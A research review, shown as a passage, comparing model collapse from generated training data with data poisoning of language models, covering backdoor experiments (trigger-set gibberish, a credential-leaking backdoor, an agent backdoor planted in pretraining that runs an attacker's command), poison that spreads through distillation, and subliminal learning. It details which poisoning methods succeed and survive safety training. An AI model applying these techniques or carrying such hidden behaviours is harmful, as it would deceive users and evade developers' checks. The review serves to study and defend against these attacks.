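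The language runs used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so the "real" data was itself generated. The comparison between accumulation and replacement still holds, but stories for small children contain few rare facts or unusual words that a model could lose.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from the code, on photographs of real faces from the CelebA collection. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, the generated faces became less varied until they all looked alike. Adding the output to the earlier data slowed the damage, but the error kept rising. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories almost stopped appearing. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but the next model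 learns from the generated faces, which rarely include them.

### Whether the worst results are realistic

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the alarming results come mostly from training loops that don't resemble what developers do. Deleting all the data after each round is the least realistic assumption, because existing data remains available online after a model is trained. They argue that a realistic experiment should use increasing computing power, larger and better datasets, and generated data that accumulates alongside real data, even as the share of real data falls. Two of the four authors, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation experiments.

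Schaeffer and colleagues also apply their objection about conflicting definitions to the OPT-125m experiment. In the curves from a 2023 preprint of that work, perplexity rises at first, then falls back and settles 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. They consider this evidence against collapse if collapse means error that grows without limit, or the loss of the tail or of whole clusters of real cases. The result counts as collapse only because later models began to write things the original never would have.

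The objection is convincing as far as average error goes. Replacing the original data is a useful stress test but a poor guide to real training, and none of the language models in the accumulation runs got worse by that measure. The best reply is that average error can hold steady while a model loses variety and rare cases, so it is the wrong measure to watch. The disappearing glasses suggest that such losses can occur even when the original data stays in the training set. Schaeffer and colleagues largely accept this. They predict that models will lose some real tail data, but say it is unclear how much and how fast.

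A biomedical experiment shows that a general score can be misleading. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 5,000 questions about biomedical research. They then retrained each model three times, each time on the previous version's answers. They also retrained control models the same number of times on the original human answers, which separates the effect of generated data from that of repeated fine-tuning.

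They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it named the same diseases as an expert's answer. For the larger model, this score fell by 0.13 in the loop and rose by 0.01 in the control. Answers in the loop also grew from 42 words to 60, while those in the control became shorter. Perplexity was a poor measure of the damage. In the smaller model, it rose by 9.8 in the loop and by 11.9 in the control, which would suggest that the human answers did more harm.

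The disease score requires exact matches, so an answer that said "heart attack" where the expert wrote "myocardial infarction" would lose credit. The experiment also replaced all the human answers and used only two random seeds. It is good evidence that fluency and content can diverge, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer kept the human answers.

*SynthSentry* (2026) cites scaling-law research that found that collapse cuts off the tail of the distribution instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which language models trained on generated text lost variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning.

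### From new images to copies

Models can also lose variety by copying their training data. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise, on up to 32,768 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each new model trained only on images generated by the previous one. The early models produced new pictures, but after several rounds the models could only copy the generated pictures in their training sets.

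Shi and colleagues measured the change with a generalisation score, the average distance from each generated image to the closest image in the training set:

GS = (1/|G|) Σ min κ(x, z).

Here G is the set of generated images, κ is a measure of distance, and for each generated image x the minimum is over all training images z. A score near zero means the model is copying its training images. The score fell almost exponentially over the rounds, and more slowly for larger datasets. With only 1,024 images, the model copied from the start.

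They trace the copying to the falling entropy of the training data, which they estimate from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. In each round, the generated images form tighter clusters. The next dataset has as many images but less information, which makes it easier to memorise, and a model that memorises it produces still tighter clusters. The clusters remain spread over roughly the same range, so overall variance is a much weaker guide to copying than entropy.

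The correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the generalisation score was 0.91, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both quantities are calculated from distances between neighbouring images. Shi and colleagues got better evidence by changing the training data directly. They generated twice as many images as they needed and trained on only the most widely spaced ones. They judged the results by FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Training on all the images gave an FID of 49.5, while keeping 80% of them gave 38.2. Keeping only 20% gave 56.0, presumably because too few images remained.

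The generalisation score also fell when the original images stayed in the pool, which suggests that replacing them is not the only cause of copying. Those loops ran for fewer than ten rounds, so it is unknown whether the score would have dropped to zero or levelled off. The models were also tiny, and Shi and colleagues leave language to future work.

### A fast collapse caused by the sampler

Some reports of rapid collapse may be caused more by software than by generated data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one using random numbers determined by a seed. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws if the prompts share a seed. A token favoured by the random draws at the tenth position in one text is then likely to be favoured there in many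 unrelated texts. If researchers reuse the seed for the next generation of the model, the draws favour the same tokens again, and the model has already learned to favour them.

Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing a seed from that of reusing it. They had StableLM-2-1.6B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, continue thousands of Wikipedia passages. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 2,100 of these continuations. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. This fraction started at 0.98 or higher in every case.

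| | One seed for all prompts | A separate seed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Same seeds in every generation** | 0.15 | 0.998 |
| **New seeds in every generation** | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Variety collapsed only when the prompts shared a seed and every generation reused it. The damage persisted when Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed again, with 46% of the collapsed model's texts still containing the phrase that had come to dominate its output.

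No one knows how many published results have this fault. Liu and Han checked one other project, in which Kazdan and colleagues had fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model. In one round, three quarters of the training rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not test whether this repetition changed the project's conclusions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated their stories with vLLM, but Liu and Han did not examine the seeds used for those stories. The fault can't explain the OPT-125m result, because ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

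With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their output, as scored by another model, was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three models became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts, but almost every four-word sequence was still unique, so a check on variety alone would not have detected the problem.

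The damage is therefore typically gradual and broad, although there are exceptions. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, most of the deterioration in models that generate the shapes of drug molecules happened in the first round of replacement. The damage is broad in that nobody selects a particular fact or prompt for it. The theory predicts that rare cases disappear first, and the missing glasses and the vanishing drug names in He and colleagues' glaucoma notes fit that prediction. Few of the other experiments tracked rare cases separately, so there is less evidence for this order than for gradual decline.

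### Larger models and the generated share

The repeated pretraining runs stopped at 126 million parameters because each round requires training another model from scratch. Experiments on how much generated text to include in pretraining have been much larger. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, compared more than 1,000 language models trained on web text, generated text or mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on generated textbooks gave notably higher losses on many kinds of text.

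These results rule out the idea that any substantial share of generated text spoils a model. But the experiments compare mixtures of data rather than successive generations, so they can't show what would happen if each model were trained on web text rephrased by the previous one. And because their main measure is average loss, they can't show whether rare knowledge would survive.

### From one loop to many developers

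In a closed loop, researchers can vary the number of rounds, the share of generated data or the amount of real data one at a time, and see how each affects the next model. This is how they established that keeping the original data limits the damage.

The web differs from a closed loop because many developers train different models on overlapping parts of it, and people choose, correct or discard generated text before they publish it. An experiment with a single model can't show whether the errors of different models would cancel out or reinforce one another.

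Liu and Han ran a small, partial simulation of a shared web, in which three models wrote into one pool of 2,100 texts and then all trained on it. In one trio, two models collapsed when the seed was shared and reused, which reduced the variety of the whole pool. With separate seeds, all three kept their variety. In another trio, separate seeds also preserved the variety of wording, but the pool's average content drifted as far as it had with the reused seed. Mixing three models was therefore not enough to stop the drift. However, each model contributed a fixed share of the texts, and no new human writing entered the pool.

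## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted data

Researchers can test poisoning with a single round of training. They add harmful examples to a dataset, train a model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, because researchers can easily count how often the trigger sets off the planted behaviour and how often that behaviour appears without the trigger.

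Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 15 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant on the web. If attackers needed a fixed share, models would become harder to poison as their training data grew.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model used 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained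 the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. The collapse experiments mostly used perplexity to measure how well a model predicts real text, but here it measures how random the model's own writing is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

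The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, although the poisoned share of its data was about 22 times smaller.

The researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data, so they could see how many a model had read when the backdoor appeared. According to charts that Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published with its summary, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models showed little effect until they had read 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Perplexity after the trigger then rose steeply. In the 600-million-parameter model, the rise came after about 150 to 250 poisoned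 documents, and at roughly the same point whether the model trained on half, the usual amount or twice the usual amount of data. This is the clearest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, because only the amount of clean data changed.

### Why the count matters more than the share

Clean documents almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't counteract the attack the way clean data points counteract an attempt to shift a mean. If a phrase appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, the training data contains no other continuation for that phrase, whether the rest of the dataset has a million documents or a billion. The attack's success then depends mainly on whether 250 examples are enough for the model to learn the pattern.

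This explanation is an inference from the experiment's design. Souly and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by their extra clean data. The two explanations are compatible.

They also tested the effect of the number of poisoned examples in a different model and with a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor worked about as often in runs that had seen the same number of them.

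The number of poisoned examples needed did rise when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, it would learn more from ten poisoned examples spread over ten updates than from ten in a single update.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Across the same range of dataset sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%.

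The count in the GPT-3.5 runs was nearly constant, but not exactly. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

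### What the 250 figure leaves open

The number 250 is specific to this experiment. Even with the dataset size fixed, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, depending on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. The number also depends on the planted behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to leak a user's credentials on cue. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half the data.

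The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviours were simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend will hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails. Earlier work had found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish output. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, rather than writing enough of them.

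By contrast, the number of pages needed to teach a model a false fact may grow with the amount of accurate text on the subject. A page with the wrong dose of a common painkiller competes with every page that gives the right one. A false dose for a rarely prescribed drug would take fewer pages, because few accurate pages mention the drug. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but if this is right, the rare facts that model collapse tends to erase are also the easiest for an attacker to falsify.

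### Whether later training removes the poison

A backdoor planted in pretraining might not survive the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues say they did not test their backdoors against realistic fine-tuning of this kind, though they ran some simpler tests.

In Pythia, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

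The simulation probably overstates what a developer could achieve. The researchers knew that the planted behaviour was answering in German, so they could train directly against it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to hope that general safety training covers it.

Other experiments have found more persistent backdoors. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned models during pretraining and then put them through alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and harmless. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. According to Souly and colleagues, however, most of the study's backdoors for unlocking harmful answers did not survive. This may be because safety training directly discourages harmful answers but has little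 to do with gibberish.

Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in one of Anthropic's Claude models. These backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Whether a backdoor persists therefore seems to depend on the planted behaviour, the size of the model and the kind of training that follows. No single experiment has varied all three.

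### A backdoor in an agent

The most complete test so far concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands as well as writing text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer, even if all later training was clean.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of this text, or about half a million documents. The models then went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on instructions and command-line tasks, training on preferences for safe answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

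Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document: conversations that showed the malicious behaviour and ordinary prose that described it as a fact. The prose worked much better. With the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time using prose and 3.2% using conversations.

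The 92.7% figure is the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, it did so 50.9% of the time. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The lower figure is a better guide to the risk from any one request. The table gives both figures for the prose documents, after all three stages of clean training.

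| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 | File path, single attempt | Unusual string, at least once in 32 | Unusual string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three random seeds, and the results varied widely between seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, they ranged from 24% to 84% of prompts. The rise with model size is still notable because all three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. If the rise continues, larger models would be more vulnerable, but the largest model here is small by current standards.

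Clean training did not remove the backdoor and at first made it work more often. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger worked on 30% of prompts after pretraining, 92% after fine-tuning, 91% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Hu and colleagues explain that after pretraining the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, and that it produced the malicious command more often once fine-tuning taught it that format.

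The experiment gives less support to the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every setting that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500, in the largest model, the unusual string worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts.

Larger doses gave erratic results. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the unusual string, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models had more clean data, so the poisoned share fell as model size increased, and neither the count nor the share explains the pattern. But each result comes from a single run and may be mostly noise. It remains unknown whether a fixed number of documents is enough to plant an action that survives later training.

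Hu and colleagues credit Souly et al. with showing that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training. This overstates the earlier result, because Souly et al. did not test realistic later training, and their simulated safety training removed most of the effect.

### Why benchmark scores looked normal

The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After later training, the models poisoned with prose documents got the start of a command right on 67.2% of command-line tasks and the whole command right on 11.5%. The unpoisoned model scored 64.6% and 11.9%.

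Poisoning unsurprisingly had little effect on benchmark scores, because benchmark questions don't contain the trigger and 99.9% of the training data was clean. When Hu and colleagues gave the poisoned agents tasks without the trigger, the agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Souly and colleagues also found little effect in Pythia, where poisoning changed scores on eight benchmarks by no more than one percentage point.

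A poisoned model can even score higher on benchmarks than a clean one. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama model answered 95% correctly, compared with 50% after fine-tuning on clean data and 75% after fine-tuning on data that included poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned dataset preserved more ability because it was more varied. Fine-tuning caused the drop in both models, and the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

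### False facts that need no trigger

An attacker who wants to mislead everyone who asks about a subject can poison the data without using a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which they call belief manipulation. They poisoned the pretraining data so that models would favour one product over another, or one side of a factual comparison. After alignment training, the models were consistently biased towards the attacker's choice, including on questions that had not appeared in the poisoned data. The researchers point out that companies would have a financial reason to use such an attack.

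Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on medical models in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. This attack also needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about an affected subject could receive a harmful answer.

In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share would be 150 million tokens, over 350 times as many as in the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. The medical result therefore doesn't show that a few hundred false pages could mislead a large model about a well-documented drug. That would depend on whether the number of false pages needed stays constant as the number of accurate ones grows.

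Ordinary tests may not catch this kind of damage either. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, a trade-press article about the study, calls for "rigorous validation techniques beyond conventional benchmarking". A medical benchmark is more likely to expose a false fact than to set off a hidden trigger, because its questions are about medicine. But it has a limited number of questions, and a model can score well while being wrong about a drug that none of them mentions.

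### How the damage differs from collapse

All these attacks took effect within a single round of pretraining or fine-tuning, whereas collapse usually builds up over several rounds. A developer who never trains on generated data would avoid collapse but could still release a poisoned model.

Poisoning can also have a much narrower effect than early collapse, which affects rare cases across many subjects at once. The file-path backdoor changed what the agent did when one company's name appeared, and changed almost nothing else.

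An attacker can also target a common fact, which early collapse would probably leave intact, although accurate text about that fact may make it harder to change. If a model used for questions about medicines could no longer describe a rare antidote, either poisoning or collapse could be responsible. Early collapse would be an unlikely explanation if the model gave the wrong dose of aspirin but still described rare antidotes correctly.

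These differences are weaker when poisoning is untargeted, because an attack on availability does broad damage, as late collapse does. The share of poisoned data would probably matter more in an untargeted attack, because the corrupted examples would have to compete with clean data on every subject. The near-constant count of poisoned examples comes from experiments on backdoors with rare triggers, so it is weak evidence of how many an untargeted attack would need.

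A backdoored model can misbehave even without the trigger if it was trained on too little clean data. In the credential-leaking experiment, Pallakonda and colleagues successfully poisoned 36 models using at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of these almost never misbehaved without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, the same was true of only 7 of 27 models. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the behaviour, while the ratio of poisoned to clean examples largely determined whether the behaviour stayed hidden without the trigger.

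Broad poisoning and collapse may produce different kinds of bad text. Collapse usually makes most of a model's output more predictable, whereas an attacker can make it more random. Souly and colleagues describe their gibberish attack as causing "a collapse in the generative distribution of the model", but this is not model collapse, because it involved no feedback loop and occurred only after the trigger. An attacker could also make a model dull and repetitive, and its output would then look much like a collapsed model's. In that case, examining earlier versions of the model would be more informative than examining its output, because collapse should have caused milder losses in them, while a poisoned model's predecessor may have been sound.

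## Experiments in which the two overlap

The collapse experiments had no attacker, and most of the poisoning experiments ended after one round of training. A developer could unknowingly use a poisoned model to write training data for the next one. The poison might then spread from model to model, or disappear along with other rare material.

### Why most poison does not spread

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 4,000 or 5,000 instructions and answers, 2% of them poisoned. They then had the poisoned model answer ordinary prompts, as a developer would to produce training data. They measured how often the attack worked on the poisoned model and the infection rate, the share of generated answers that contained the planted content.

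The table gives some of their results. One attack taught the model that the mathematical constant e is 3.14 (it is about 2.718). The others were backdoors.

| Ordinary attack | Success on the poisoned model | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| False value of e, planted as plain text | 84% | 1.10% |
| False value of e, planted in answers | 100% | 0.22% |
| Trigger for negative comments | 100% | 0.45% |
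| Trigger for refusing requests | 100% | 0.02% |
| Trigger for unlocking harmful answers | 85% | 0.00% |

Liang and colleagues describe the infection rate of ordinary attacks as below 0.1%, but several of their figures are higher. The highest, 1.10%, is still below the 2% share of poison in the original training data.

The poison rarely appeared because few prompts concerned the poisoned subject. A model that insults a politician whenever his name comes up will do so in generated data only if some prompts lead it to mention him. Liang and colleagues searched about 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets for the subjects of their attacks, and found that at most 0.24% of the prompts in any dataset were relevant. They argue that poisoning the first model more heavily would not help an attacker, because someone else chooses the prompts.

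A rare drug can similarly drop out of generated data because few prompts lead to it. A developer who wrote prompts about rare drugs to keep them in the training data would presumably also elicit any poisoned content about those drugs.

A low infection rate is also less reassuring in a large dataset. At 0.22%, 5,000 generated answers would include 11 with the false value of e, but a million would include 2,200. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, a large generated dataset might still poison a model trained on it. To transfer a backdoor, the generated data would also have to contain the trigger next to the bad behaviour.

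De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2 to teach a clean student model, with prompts from a popular public dataset. The triggers produced harmful answers in 10% to 93% of tests on the teachers, but in less than 6% on the students. Words from the triggers appeared in only about 1% of the prompts. Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and this also keeps the backdoor from spreading to students.

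### Attacks that do spread

Liang and colleagues then designed the Virus Infection Attack to make a poisoned model insert planted content into answers on unrelated subjects. In most versions, between 14% and 88% of the generated answers contained the planted content. They also trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's output. The success of an ordinary attack dropped sharply after the first generation, while the Virus Infection Attack kept working and improved somewhat.

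Making the poison spread weakened its effect on the first model. Backdoors for refusing requests worked 54% to 100% of the time in their ordinary form, but 28% to 58% of the time in their spreading form. A mixture of ordinary and spreading poison recovered most of this loss. The infection rate overstates the harm, because it counts the planted text even where the model contradicts it. In one answer, the model stated that e is 3.14 and immediately added that this is actually the value of π. The most infectious versions would be obvious to anyone who read a few answers, since a remark about a politician would keep appearing in travel plans and film scripts.

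An attacker who can guess the prompts can use a less conspicuous method. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, assumed that a few contractors who write a teacher's fine-tuning examples are malicious. With only 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the set, the teacher gave biased answers on the targeted task 69.4% of the time, and the student did so 76.9% of the time. In one example, a model asked to summarise a product review adds a recommendation for a particular shop.

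This result differs from the low infection rates because the attackers in this experiment had sample prompts for the task on which the student would train, so the poisoned subject came up constantly in the generated data. In another version of the attack, aimed at many tasks at once, the bias appeared roughly 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks that neither had trained on. Poisoning can evidently grow stronger from one model to the next, at least over one step.

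When a model rephrases web pages, any poison on them enters its prompt. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that rewriting removed crude poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. A model that rewrites a page faithfully will repeat its false claims, even if nobody has poisoned the model.

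Transfer also depends on how much of the teacher's output the student trains on. A student usually trains on the text alone, but some developers also have access to the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible words. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a backdoor for refusing requests passed weakly or not at all through generated text, but substantially through these probabilities. The teacher may give a refusal a slightly higher probability without ever writing one, and the student can learn from that difference. De Muri and colleagues designed a backdoor to pass through these probabilities, and it worked on students up to about 60% of the time. An ordinary web crawl collects only text, so it would not expose a model to this kind of transfer.

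### Steering a loop through its users' choices

An attacker can also influence a loop without planting any content. Some image services show users several generated pictures and use the ones they pick to train the next model. Ferbach and colleagues had shown that such a loop drifts towards whatever users like best. Wei and Zhang (2025) asked what happens if a rival company pays some users to pick badly, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*.

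In their model, the chance that a genuine user picks an output x is proportional to its appeal, w(x). A fraction φ of the users are malicious and pick in proportion to a different score, v(x). If users choose among many outputs and the next model trains only on the chosen ones, Wei and Zhang's update rule implies that the average appeal changes in each round by

(1 − φ) Var(w)/E(w) + φ Cov(w, v)/E(v),

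where the averages, variance and covariance are over the current model's outputs. The variance term is never negative, so genuine users always push the average up. The covariance term is positive if the malicious users tend to favour the same outputs as everyone else, and negative if they favour the opposite. Wei and Zhang prove that the loop still converges on the outputs genuine users like best when the correlation is positive. When it is negative, this guarantee is lost.

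The attack can still fail when the guarantee is lost. Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, and genuine users give the first three times the weight of the second, while malicious users do the reverse. The correlation is negative, but if 20% of users are malicious, the rule still leads to a model that produces only the first kind. Malicious users have a lasting effect only when they exceed 25% of users. At 40%, the loop settles at 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second.

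In Wei and Zhang's experiments, a smaller distortion was enough. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated users who ranked the classes, with airplanes first and automobiles second. In each round, a diffusion model generated 50,000 images and trained on a selection of 25,000. The researchers reversed the preference in 20% of the comparisons between pairs of images, choosing the pairs whose reversal would do the most damage. The model came to produce mostly the least popular classes, such as horses and ships. Reversing a random 20% had a weaker and more erratic effect. The chosen reversals may have had such a strong effect because a reward model, which learns to predict users' preferences, selected the images. Reversed comparisons can distort a reward model's score for every image, whereas a malicious user in the two-picture example controls only one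 choice at a time.

The damage built up over the rounds, as it does in collapse. After one round, the generated images scored an average of 6.36 on a scale from 1 to 10 with honest choices, and between 5.47 and 5.65 with various attacks. In later rounds, the honest loop kept improving while the attacked one kept getting worse. The images did not become noticeably less sharp or realistic, so checking image quality would not have revealed the attack.

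The loop without an attacker also lost variety, because it produced more and more airplanes. This could count as collapse under the definitions that concern variety, even though the simulated users got what they had chosen. In this experiment, the attacker changed what the model narrowed towards but did not cause the narrowing.

Wei and Zhang also mixed real photographs into the training data. This brought the proportions of the ten classes closer to those in the real data, but not closer to what users preferred, and they conclude that a limited amount of real data does not defend against the attack. That conclusion is fair if the developer wants to please users, but the photographs would help a developer who wanted the model to represent the real world, because they counteract the drift towards horses and ships. The experiment had no human users, and Wei and Zhang assume that the attacker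 knows how many of the reversals will reach the training set, which a real attacker might not.

### Subliminal learning

Someone inspecting the generated data could in principle see the problem in both the spreading attack and the curation attack, but not in subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers. The student then tended to name that animal as its favourite. They saw the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They also reported it for harmful tendencies and for training data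 made up of code or written reasoning.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on animal preferences and extended it to preferences for people. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. A Qwen student whose teacher had been told to like Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. They also trained a classifier to distinguish one set of numbers from a teacher that liked pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

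The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In Qwen, the preference for three animals fell after training on numbers from teachers that favored them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related preferences as well, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own, so an attacker could not rely on passing on exactly the intended trait.

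The teacher and student usually have to start from the same base model. Xie and Hu report that the original experiments found no transfer when the two started from different ones. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, slightly changing the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The same preference corresponds to a different direction in a different model. They found that a shift taken from Qwen helped to predict numbers written by Qwen, while one taken from another model, OLMo, made those predictions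 worse.

It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the role of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. With a medium-sized addition, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. With a very large addition, the effect nearly disappeared, and it disappeared completely when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training.

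These results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile in open models, but they do not show whether it is fragile in the OpenAI models used in the original study. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works and no longer offers it for those models, so nobody outside the company can repeat those experiments.

Besides the single round of training, Xie and Hu give two reasons for separating subliminal learning from collapse: the trait may be harmless, and it comes from an outside instruction instead of the model's own accumulated errors. However, the training also did some general damage in the animal experiment, where the share of Qwen's answers that simply named an animal, as the question asked, fell from about 99% to about 50%. Nobody seems to have established whether traits persist over many rounds, which Xie and Hu list as an open question.

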